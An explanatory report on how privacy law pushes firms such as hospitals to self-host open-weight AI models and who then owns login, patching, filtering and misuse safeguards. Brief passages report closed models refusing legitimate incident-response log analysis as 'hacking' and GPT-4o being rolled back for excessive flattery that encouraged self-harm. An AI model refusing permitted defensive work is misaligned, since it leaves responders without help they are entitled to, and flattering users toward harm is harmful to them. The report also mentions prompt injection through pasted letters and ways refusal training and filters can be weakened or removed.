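# Who Is Responsible for Safety When Privacy Rules Lead Firms to Run Open-Weight AI Models Themselves

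## Self-hosted models and the safeguards that come with a hosted service

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights (the numbers adjusted during training), anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware without contacting the company that trained it. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), and some licences restrict commercial use. People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

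The other way to use a model is through a hosted service. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) or a cloud company runs the model, and customers send it prompts over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company that controls the API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its usage policy and withdraw a model that turns out to have problems. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, because the copies were on other people's machines.

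Open-weight models appeal to firms that hold patient records, legal files or bank data because the prompts can stay on machines that the firms control. Self-hosting means running a model on the firm's own hardware or on cloud servers that it administers. Most of the provider's checks are not included in the download, so someone at the firm has to replace them or the firm will run the model without them.

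### A hospital group and its letters

A hypothetical hospital group has 2,000 staff. Its doctors receive long letters about their patients from other clinics and want software that summarizes each letter in half a page.

To host this itself, the group needs the weights, which it can download from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Serving software, such as vLLM or Ollama, loads the weights and answers requests. Staff need an interface, perhaps a page inside the records system. A document store holds the letters, and a small program fetches the right one and pastes it into the prompt. If the model also needs to look up a lab result or file the finished summary, the group must connect tools, which are functions the model can call.

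University Hospital Bonn runs such a system for more than 10,000 employees. Its designers warn in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) that local hardware alone does not guarantee secure handling of patient data. The system still depends on open-source components, model-loading code and networked support services, any of which can give attackers a way in. Another hospital, described in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, trained an open-weight model on 14,479 of its own physicians' letters so that it could draft new ones in the hospital's style.

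Some of this work falls to the hospital even if it never self-hosts. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a model service into layers. With a public API, the provider runs only the model, the serving software and the gateway that customers connect to. The customer assembles the prompt from instructions, user input and documents, and connects the tools. Prompt assembly is vulnerable because the model receives instructions and documents as a single stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. A letter from an outside clinic could contain a sentence that the model treats as a command.

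Several parties shape the result. The developer trained the model. A maintainer, either a company or volunteers, publishes the serving software. The hospital group will probably hire an integrator, a firm that assembles the pieces into a working system. The hospital group is the deployer, because it puts the system to use in its own work, and its doctors and secretaries are the users. The patients in the letters have the most to lose and usually have no say in how the system is set up.

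### Four ways to get the letters summarised

The group could buy a hosted service on ordinary terms. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content from most of its models by default, but requires 30 days' retention for its most capable ones, including Claude Fable 5.2.

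It could also ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Both companies grant this customer by customer, with exceptions. OpenAI still retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, and it does not offer zero retention for its top models without express authorisation. OpenAI also makes approved customers "responsible for ensuring their users abide by" its usage policies. A hospital may not need zero retention, because Anthropic has a separate contract for US health data, with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers who sign it that they do not need both.

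A third possibility is to let a cloud company run an open-weight model, as Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each model into accounts that the model's developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor logs. AWS itself may still run automated abuse detection. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores flagged traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models for up to 30 days unless an eligible customer obtains an exemption, but this rule does not apply to the open-weight gpt-oss models. So even within one cloud, a customer who wants less retention has a reason to pick the open-weight model.

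When the group fully self-hosts a model, it administers everything. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) describes a design for summarizing hospital records with either a hosted or a local model. According to the paper, the local option adds the work of packaging, monitoring and upgrading the model and tuning its performance.

Who administers the server matters more than where it is. Microsoft has offered two kinds of deployment in the older, "classic" version of its Foundry portal. With a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs the infrastructure. With managed compute, the customer manages dedicated virtual machines that hold the model's weights, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. Microsoft lists content filtering as a feature of the serverless option but not of managed compute. A hospital that chose managed compute would be self-hosting in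 every way that matters here, even though its letters would be in a Microsoft data centre.

### Security safeguards and misuse safeguards

Security safeguards protect the system and its data from intruders and leaks, while misuse safeguards stop or detect harmful use of the model by people who have access to it. Either kind can fail while the other still works.

Suppose the integrator opens the hospital's server to the internet for a weekend test and forgets to set a password. A stranger finds it and copies 4,000 letters. This is purely a security failure, because the model still refuses harmful requests and the filters still work, but the stranger never made a harmful request.

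Now suppose the server has a password, encrypted connections and current software. A billing clerk with a valid login uses the model to write letters in the hospital's style that ask elderly patients to pay a fake invoice. The security measures don't prevent this, because they protect against intruders and leaks. The hospital has no filter to catch such a request, and nobody reading the logs who would notice forty similar letters in a week.

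Logs help a firm trace an intruder or catch a clerk who misuses the system, and the firm needs a plan for responding to either. The safeguards divide among the parties roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | Guards against | Hosted service, ordinary retention | Hosted service, zero data retention | Open-weight model hosted by a cloud company | Full self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Intruders | Provider; firm manages its keys and staff accounts | Provider; firm manages its keys and staff accounts | Cloud company; firm manages its accounts | Firm |
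| Encryption | Intruders | Provider | Provider | Cloud company; firm chooses extra settings | Firm |
| Patching | Intruders | Provider | Provider | Cloud company | Maintainer writes fixes; firm installs them |
| Logging | Both | Provider keeps abuse logs; firm keeps its own records | Firm; provider keeps little beyond flagged content | Firm, with the cloud company's tools | Firm |
| Refusal training | Misuse | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless later training weakens it |
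| Input and output filters | Misuse | Provider | Provider | Cloud company, depending on product and settings | Firm |
| Monitoring across sessions | Misuse | Provider | Limited at provider; otherwise firm | Cloud company, at its discretion | Firm |
| Account bans | Misuse | Provider | Provider | Cloud company | Firm, over its own users only |
| Incident response | Both | Provider for its systems; firm for its own | Provider for its systems; firm for its own | Cloud company for its systems; firm for its own | Firm |

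Microsoft tells firms with their own data centres that "you own the whole stack". The software used to serve models doesn't come with every safeguard switched on. Ollama requires no login for its local API. This does little harm on a laptop, where the default address is reachable only from the same machine, but it matters a great deal once someone opens the server to a network for 2,000 staff. vLLM has an optional key that protects only part of the server, and vLLM's *Security* advises operators to put a separate gateway in front for further login checks, rate limits and logs. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* describes such a key as basic protection and suggests adding encryption for systems in real use. vLLM does leave external tools off until the operator turns them on.

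A provider can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model helps only those who install it, as Tse and colleagues point out. When something goes wrong at night, a hospital running its own model relies on its own on-call staff, while OpenAI has a security team on call around the clock, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

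Refusal training is the only misuse safeguard contained in the model's weights. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken it, so a hospital could weaken it by tuning a model on its own letters. Some developers also publish guard models, which are separate models that check prompts or answers and block or flag the harmful ones, but the firm has to install them.

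Casper and colleagues observe that anyone with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable external filters of this kind. At the hospital, though, only the few people who administer the server could switch off a filter. The clerk reaches the model through a web page and has to get past whatever the administrators have installed. A self-hosted filter can therefore help prevent misuse by ordinary staff, but the hospital has one only if somebody decided to install it.

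A firm can lose some of this protection even while using a hosted service. Where OpenAI has promised zero data retention, its established automated checks evaluate each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), so they could miss a pattern like the clerk's forty letters. Account bans are also imprecise when the customer is a whole organisation. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend the customer's access, which would stop the doctors as well as the clerk. Under all four arrangements, the hospital is responsible for finding and disciplining an individual employee.

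### What "responsible" means

"Responsible" can mean doing a task, being legally liable, or deserving blame. The table uses the first sense. Microsoft does the same when it divides security duties between itself and its AI customers, generally assigning each duty to whoever performs the task. Liability depends on statutes, court rulings and contracts. Under EU data-protection law, for instance, it depends largely on which party decides why and how personal data is used. Blame is a moral judgement about who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it without an unreasonable burden.

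These kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties in a single incident. In the weekend test, the integrator was supposed to set the password. The hospital group may have legal obligations to the patients even though none of its staff touched the settings. The integrator was careless, but one might also blame a manager who didn't pay for a security review, or a maintainer whose software starts without a login.

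Companies do not always make clear what they mean by "responsible." AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for what they put in and what the model generates, which could mean that customers must check the text, answer any claim about it, or both.

Responsibility for safety is harder to allocate with open-weight models. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes. Developers usually publish a model card, which describes the model and its limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards can pass on information but cannot allocate responsibility between the developer and those who build on its work. A customer of a hosted service has a contract with the company that runs the model, whereas a hospital that downloads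 weights and serving software may have only a licence from the model's developer or the software's maintainer.

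## What privacy law and regulators say about where a model runs

A hospital group that sends patient letters to an AI company takes on legal duties it would not have if the letters stayed on its own machines. The claim that privacy rules push firms towards self-hosting is based on these extra duties. In Europe most of them come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. Health data falls into a special category with stricter conditions.

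The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The hospital group is the controller of the letters wherever the model runs, because it decided to have them summarized. An AI company that summarizes them strictly on the hospital's instructions is a processor.

### Duties that depend on an outside provider

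Article 28 requires a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and to have a written contract with them. The contract must require the processor to follow the hospital's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, delete or return the letters when the service ends, and let the hospital audit it. If the AI company rents its computers from a cloud company, the cloud company becomes a further processor, and the hospital must have authorised this, at least in general terms. This takes legal work, but little of it is specific to AI. A hospital that has an outside company host its email or appointment system should already have contracts like this.

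Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. A firm can transfer data if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, if the parties adopt safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, or if one of a few narrow exceptions applies. In July 2023 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for US companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that decision in September 2025. But the Court of Justice struck down the two previous adequacy decisions for the US, in 2015 and 2020, so a firm that relies on the current one has reason to keep a fallback.

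The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is harder to deal with by contract. It lets US authorities with a warrant or other valid order make a provider under US jurisdiction hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the provider stores that data abroad. US authorities could therefore still obtain data held in a US company's Frankfurt data centre. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order generally has no force of its own unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. US law could thus require a provider to obey an order that EU law does not recognise.

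Self-hosting removes this exposure only if no US provider handles the letters. When the hospital group runs the model on its own hardware, no US company holds the letters, even if a US company trained the model, because the developer never receives them. If the group runs the model on servers rented from a US cloud company, that company may again be subject to an order. The group can encrypt the stored letters with keys that only it holds, but an ordinary model server still has to decrypt a letter to summarize it.

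### Duties that apply wherever the model runs

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing of the measures. It has no exemption for machines in the controller's own building. A hospital that runs everything itself bears this duty alone, while one that uses a hosted service shares it with the provider, which is responsible for its own part of the system.

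Article 35 requires an impact assessment before a controller starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The controller has to describe the planned processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its measures against them. The article lists large-scale use of health data as an example of such processing. Since the duty depends on the letters and what the hospital does with them, self-hosting does not remove it. The assessment for a local system would no longer need sections on the provider and foreign transfers, but it would need added sections on patching, logins and who can read the logs.

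Of the duties people usually cite as reasons to self-host, those on processor contracts and data transfers may no longer apply when a firm runs the model itself, but those on security and impact assessments still do.

### CNIL's preference for local systems

France's data-protection authority, CNIL, goes further than the text of the law in *How to Deploy Generative AI* (2024), which advises organisations to choose a robust system and a secure way of deploying it, for example by favouring "local, secure and specialized (fine-tuned) systems". CNIL also advises organisations that use an outside provider to find out how far the provider may reuse their data, and to adapt their use accordingly.

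In a Q&A published with that advice, CNIL says the choice between on-premise systems, cloud hosting and APIs depends on the data. For non-confidential work, an organisation may consider even a consumer service, provided that staff log in with business email addresses and, where appropriate, the organisation switches off the provider's reuse of their data. For personal data or sensitive documents, CNIL writes that it "generally seems more appropriate and secure" to favour on-premise systems, because they limit the risk of a third party extracting the data. It refers readers to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, for details.

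CNIL concedes that remote hosting will often be easier because of the cost of setting up and running a local system. An organisation that hosts remotely needs a contract with the host and, where applicable, with the AI provider. The contract must specify who is responsible for what and who may access the data. Small companies and local authorities may share infrastructure if they supervise transfers and secure the data. If the host is outside the EU, or a non-European company operates it, the organisation may also have to supervise what the recipient does with the data. CNIL is most wary of APIs, which it says are controlled "almost exclusively in the hands of its supplier", and advises organisations to keep personal data out of them as far as possible.

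CNIL's guidance does support self-hosting, but it is advice, and CNIL calls its answers initial. CNIL's reason also concerns only one threat, that an outside party could obtain the data. CNIL does not compare that threat with the chance that a hospital leaves its own server open, as in the weekend test. When CNIL advises organisations to favour systems that are both local and *secure*, it assumes that they can provide the security.

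CNIL also tells organisations to check that a tool will refuse malicious or unlawful requests, and it favours fine-tuned systems. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a hospital that follows both recommendations should test refusals again after tuning. CNIL considers bans on entering confidential or personal data unnecessary for on-premise systems where the provider cannot reuse the data. Without a ban, staff will put more sensitive material into the local system, which makes it more useful to them but also more attractive to an intruder.

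Some other regulators do not make ownership of the hardware the test, though they do not advise against local hosting either. In joint guidance from May 2024, Germany's data-protection authorities prefer "closed" systems, where a limited group of users works in a sealed-off environment, to open ones. A hosted service with suitable technical limits might qualify as closed. The US Department of Health and Human Services, in its guidance on health data and cloud computing, accepts cloud hosting under a suitable contract and says it does not recommend specific technologies.

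### Controllers and processors for each way of obtaining a model

In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published an expert report it had commissioned, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025). The report assigns legal roles according to how a firm obtains its model, but Barberá stresses that the roles depend on the facts of each case. The report carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the board's official position.

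| How the firm obtains the model | Firm that uses it | Model's developer or provider | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Controller | Also a controller if it keeps or reuses data for its own purposes, such as training or monitoring | The provider, while it only follows the firm's instructions |
| Downloaded "off-the-shelf" model | Controller | Usually has no access to the firm's data; a controller if it does keep some for its own purposes | A platform that hosts the model on the firm's instructions |
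| Model the firm develops itself | Controller | The same organisation | Any outside company that handles data for the firm |
| Agent that calls outside tools | Main controller | Also a controller if it keeps interaction data for its own purposes | Outside tools and cloud services that act on the firm's instructions |

The first row is not fully settled. Barberá doubts that the provider of a hosted service can easily remain only a processor, because it owns the model, and suggests that joint controllership may fit better where the provider uses data for its own purposes. Joint controllers have to agree on who performs which duties. On this reading, a provider that keeps prompts to look for misuse may become a controller of the patients' data. A hospital's lawyers may then see this safeguard mainly as a privacy problem.

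A firm's practical duties grow as it takes over more of the system. According to Barberá, a firm that uses only the provider's own interface must manage its login credentials and follow the data-handling policies. One that connects the provider's API to its own software must also secure the connection with encryption and monitoring. A firm that builds a system on a downloaded model is responsible for "all aspects of system integration, maintenance, and security". It often does not know what was in the training data, and it still depends on the original developer for fixes to the model.

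Barberá warns that systems that connect a model to a document store, as the hospital's does, may log or cache queries and documents insecurely, and that the model may retrieve confidential records. CNIL holds a firm responsible for the processing when the firm connects a model to a store that contains personal data. It also treats a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own data as the controller for that stage and as a provider under the EU's AI Act.

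Self-hosting doesn't always remove the need for an Article 28 contract. An integrator that can read the letters while it installs or repairs the system is a processor for that work. So is a cloud company that rents out the server, even if it never reads the letters. If the developer of an open-weight model and the maintainer of the serving software never receive the letters, they have no role under the GDPR for them. The regulation's preamble says only that makers of products should be encouraged to take data protection into account. If the serving software starts without requiring a login, the hospital and any processor it has hired are responsible under the GDPR for noticing.

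### Personal data inside the model

A downloaded model may itself contain personal data, because models can memorise parts of their training text. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses this problem and advises national authorities on what to look for when they investigate. The board adopted it at the request of the Irish authority.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to get this data, and cannot simply accept a developer's claim that the model is anonymous.

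The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, though it still applies to the letters that go in and the summaries that come out. If the model is not anonymous, a firm that acquires it and processes the personal data inside is a controller in its own right. The EDPB says that authorities should examine that firm's processing as well as the developer's, and consider whether the firm appropriately assessed how the developer had trained the model. The firm should have checked where the data came from, including whether it came from a breach, and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the assessment should be. A declaration of conformity under the AI Act can count in the firm's favour, but it is not conclusive.

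A self-hosting hospital fits this description more closely than an API customer does, because it stores the weights. It may find the assessment difficult because, although it can search for rulings against the developer, it cannot feasibly trace the sources of an unpublished training set. The EDPB does not say how much an authority would expect of a hospital in that position.

Authorities that find a model was trained unlawfully can impose a fine, order the deletion of some or all of the training data and, depending on the case, order the deletion of the model itself. The provider of a hosted service would have to carry out such an order on its own servers. The EDPB notes that a developer may have to notify the firms that deploy its model when it erases data, but the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who those firms are. The hospital would then have to follow the news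 and decide whether it could keep using its copy.

The EDPB's opinion also lists output filters among the measures that can stop a deployed model from repeating personal data. Where a firm relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for processing, authorities may also give weight to limits that the developer built in and the firm cannot get around. A hospital that administers its own server can remove any filter outside the weights, so it would have fewer such limits to cite.

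### Breaches, compensation and fines

After a theft like the one in the weekend test, Article 33 requires the hospital group to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 would very probably require the group to tell the patients as well, because the medical letters could expose them to serious harm.

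A processor that discovers a breach must inform the controller without undue delay. A firm that hosts its own model loses this source of warning, except from any processors it still uses. The hospital might learn of the theft from a journalist, or from its own logs if it kept any.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers damage from an infringement to compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress. Controllers are liable for unlawful processing in which they were involved. Processors are liable only if they broke the GDPR's duties for processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. When several parties are responsible for the same damage, a patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. The patients could therefore sue the hospital for the full amount, and the hospital could then try to recover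 money from the integrator. If a hosted provider had caused the leak, the patients could sue it too, and it would quite possibly have more money to pay them.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's revenue agency (C-340/21). It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, and that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage. It also held that the controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. A hospital that runs its own model would have to prove this from its own records of patches, tests and access settings, while a hospital that uses a hosted service could draw partly on the provider's audit reports.

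Article 83 sets two tiers of fines. Failures in security, processor contracts, impact assessments or breach notification can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit rises to €20 million or 4% for unlawful transfers abroad and for breaches of the regulation's basic principles. A firm that does not send data abroad avoids the larger fine for unlawful transfers, but it could still face that fine for poor security, because keeping data secure is one of the basic principles. Each EU country decides whether and how far its authority can fine public bodies, such as public hospitals.

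The billing clerk's fake invoices raise a separate issue, which is misuse by staff. CNIL says the organisation deploying a system will generally be legally liable if its staff misuse it, and recommends training and clear rules on permitted uses. This applies under every hosting arrangement.

### Patient records and client files under other rules

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which governs how US hospitals handle patient data, has a similar structure. A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a contract that limits what it does with the data. It is also directly liable to the regulator for certain failures. Under federal guidance on cloud computing, even a host that stores only encrypted records and has no key is a business associate. A hospital that runs an open-weight model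 on rented servers therefore needs such a contract with the cloud company. It doesn't need one if it runs the model on its own hardware and no outsider handles the data.

HIPAA's security rule applies in both cases and requires a risk analysis, access controls and a way to record activity in systems that hold patient data. After a breach of unsecured data, the hospital must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must also notify the federal government within the same period. A business associate must report its own breaches to the hospital, so a hospital without one again has to detect breaches itself.

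Some national rules favour local hosting more strongly. France's public health code requires companies that host health data for hospitals to hold a special certificate, which a hospital does not need if it hosts only its own data. Hospitals can still use outside hosts, but they have fewer to choose from.

Lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality on top of privacy law. The American Bar Association's model rules require reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies this to generative AI, and tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs. The opinion also covers tools that only one firm uses, because such a tool could reveal one client's secrets to lawyers working for another client. A law firm that fine-tunes a local model on all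 of its files would have this problem even without an outside provider.

In Germany, doctors and lawyers who reveal secrets can face criminal penalties under section 203 of the criminal code. Since 2017, however, the section has allowed them to share secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires, if they bind the provider to secrecy. The section therefore does not require local hosting, although it is the rule one would most expect to do so.

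### What the Digital Omnibus had changed by December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. The part amending the AI Act has since become law, but the data protection part was still going through the EU institutions in July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the package. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

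In the best-known change, the Commission wants to extend the deadline for notifying authorities of a breach from 72 to 96 hours, and to require notification only where the breach is likely to create a high risk, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) explains. The member states also back 96 hours, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) points out that no right or obligation has changed yet. A hospital that lost 4,000 medical letters would probably have to report under either threshold.

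The Commission's dropped proposal to change the definition of personal data would have mattered more to the choice of where to run a model. Under it, information would not necessarily have been personal data even if it could be used to identify somebody. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this and kept the existing definition, with new standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers so that linking data to a person takes extra information. Under the Commission's version, a hospital might have argued that letters with the names replaced were no longer personal data when held by an AI company that could not reverse the process. That would have made hosted services easier to use and weakened a legal reason for self-hosting.

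The member states' position would also add safeguards to a proposed exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. In December, Parliament's internal negotiations were on hold because the EPP, its largest political group, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation. The 72-hour deadline and the other GDPR duties described above therefore still apply.

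### Whether the law requires local hosting

These laws allow a firm to run its model locally, but none requires it. They also allow hosted services under conditions that many firms already meet for other software. CNIL encourages local systems for personal data but accepts remote hosting with a suitable contract. The legal reasons to run a model locally are strongest when a firm holds confidential health or legal information, the available providers are American, and its lawyers doubt that the data transfer rules will stay in force.

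Even there, the firm mostly saves itself contract and transfer work, and it takes on security work that a provider would otherwise have done. That may suit a large hospital group with its own security team, but a clinic with one IT technician might find it harder to prove that its server is secure than to negotiate a contract.

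## Surveys and deployment reports: who self-hosts, why, and with what skills

The law allows both hosted services and local models, so the claim that privacy pushes firms towards self-hosting needs evidence of what firms do and why. Plenty of figures cover the use of open-weight models, but these can include firms that use a model hosted by another company. Few surveys ask who runs the model, so figures on self-hosting are scarce.

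### Gateway traffic

The most prominent figures come from Vercel, a company whose AI gateway passes requests from its customers' applications to the models they choose. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was 7% in December 2025, according to Gillin, and had reached 71.5% by September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). Their share of spending is much lower. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) calculates from the August data that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model.

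Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) describes the gateway as carrying traffic between "production applications and AI labs". A hospital that summarized letters on its own machine would not need to send them through Vercel, so its use would not count towards any of these shares.

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of estimated spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – | Gillin |
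| April 2026 | 11% | – | Vercel |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | 36% | – | Vaughan-Nichols |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| September 2026 | 71.5% | 23% | EconoTimes |

Token shares also give most weight to the heaviest users. In June, when open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran such a model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The share also differs between platforms. At Databricks, a data-platform company, it was 7.3% in July and 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). Vercel's July share was about five times Databricks's share that month.

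Constellation Research expects firms to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because specialist companies will run the models for them. One of these, Together AI, says its monthly traffic grew from about 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens in nine months.

### Surveys of use

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, to survey 1,494 developers adding AI features to applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of the developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of those who used open models, 51% had one in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. These figures are shares of developers, not firms, and they count developers who call an open-weight model through someone else's API as users of open models.

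In an earlier survey, McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025), 63% of respondents said their organisation used an open-source AI model, but one team trying out one model is enough for a yes. Kulp (2026) interviewed executives in August 2026 for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* and found that open-weight models were "far from the norm" in large firms, though more popular in highly regulated industries. More firms may adopt them. EconoTimes reports that Capgemini, a consultancy, surveyed 259 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and 58% expected to use open-weight models more.

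VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring self-hosting. In September 2026 VentureBeat surveyed 102 people who worked at or advised organisations with at least 100 employees. It asked those planning to adopt a new AI computing platform within a year which ones they were considering. Of the 62 who named a platform, 8% (about five people) named a cluster of their own processors and 5% (about three) named a self-managed open-source system. Far more named a large cloud company. The sample is tiny, and the question leaves out firms that are content with a server they already own. In the same survey, 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. A firm that doesn't know this would also find it hard to say which safeguards its models lack.

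Companies that sell products for self-hosting report much higher numbers. Cloudian, which sells storage for private data centres, reported in its *2026 Enterprise AI Infrastructure Survey Report* (2026) that 93% of enterprises had moved some AI work back onto their own premises, were in the middle of a move or were considering one. That figure combines firms that have moved with firms only considering it. Broadcom, which sells private-cloud software, found that 41% of its respondents expected to run production AI in public clouds, down from 56% a year earlier, according to StorageReview. Private clouds can run all kinds of AI software, so this decline doesn't show how many open-weight models are self-hosted either.

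None of these surveys supports a firm estimate of how many firms self-host. The share is probably still small outside regulated industries.

### Privacy among the other motives

Broadcom also asked what mattered most in deciding where to run computing work. Security and compliance came first, chosen by 32%, ahead of cost, performance and scalability, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). But cost was the top concern about public clouds, at 31%, overtaking security for the first time. "Security and compliance" also covers worries about both GDPR transfers and hackers, and a respondent worried about hackers might be safer with a hosted service.

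Developers give a similar mix of reasons. Mozilla reports that cost and privacy were their top reasons for choosing models. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports that "security, privacy, or compliance concerns" were the second most common difficulty developers had with open models, named by 26%, just behind computing costs at 27%. Deloitte, drawing on its work with clients, lists protecting sensitive data among the advantages of closed models. So privacy can count for or against an open-weight model, depending on whether a firm is more worried about its provider or about its own ability to keep data safe.

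Cost explains the growth in open-weight traffic well, but it explains self-hosting poorly. The low prices on Vercel's gateway are for models run by another company, which spreads the cost of hardware over many users. A firm with its own processors pays for them even when they are idle. In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of enterprises with AI in production said the processors they used sat idle at least half the time. Self-hosting can still be cheaper for heavy, steady use. In a report by Cisco, which sells data-centre equipment, 54% said local hardware was more cost-effective for training models, but training is a different job from answering requests.

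Some executives are more worried about trade secrets than about personal data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes fears that AI companies will learn how their customers work and then compete with them. These fears grew in June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most powerful models. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that firms pay for AI twice, with money and with "the proprietary knowledge you must reveal". OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data. The GDPR has little bearing on secret formulas or pricing strategies, but firms that want to protect them may end up self-hosting for much the same reason as hospitals.

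Firms also commonly self-host to customise models. Falconer writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (2026) that firms want control over how a model behaves as well as where their data goes. They can get much of that control from a hosting company. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other companies, says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research.

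Firms also fear losing access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A firm that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it through such a dispute. In a Red Hat survey, 67% of UK IT decision makers said they had an exit plan in case their main AI provider restricted service, but 43% of the organisations with a plan still expected moderate or significant disruption. Red Hat sells open-source software, so it benefits when firms worry about losing access.

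Provider refusals can have a similar effect. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), leading closed models refused to analyse the logs of a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The company's responders instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. Still, the case shows that a firm may choose an open-weight model partly because it has fewer misuse safeguards.

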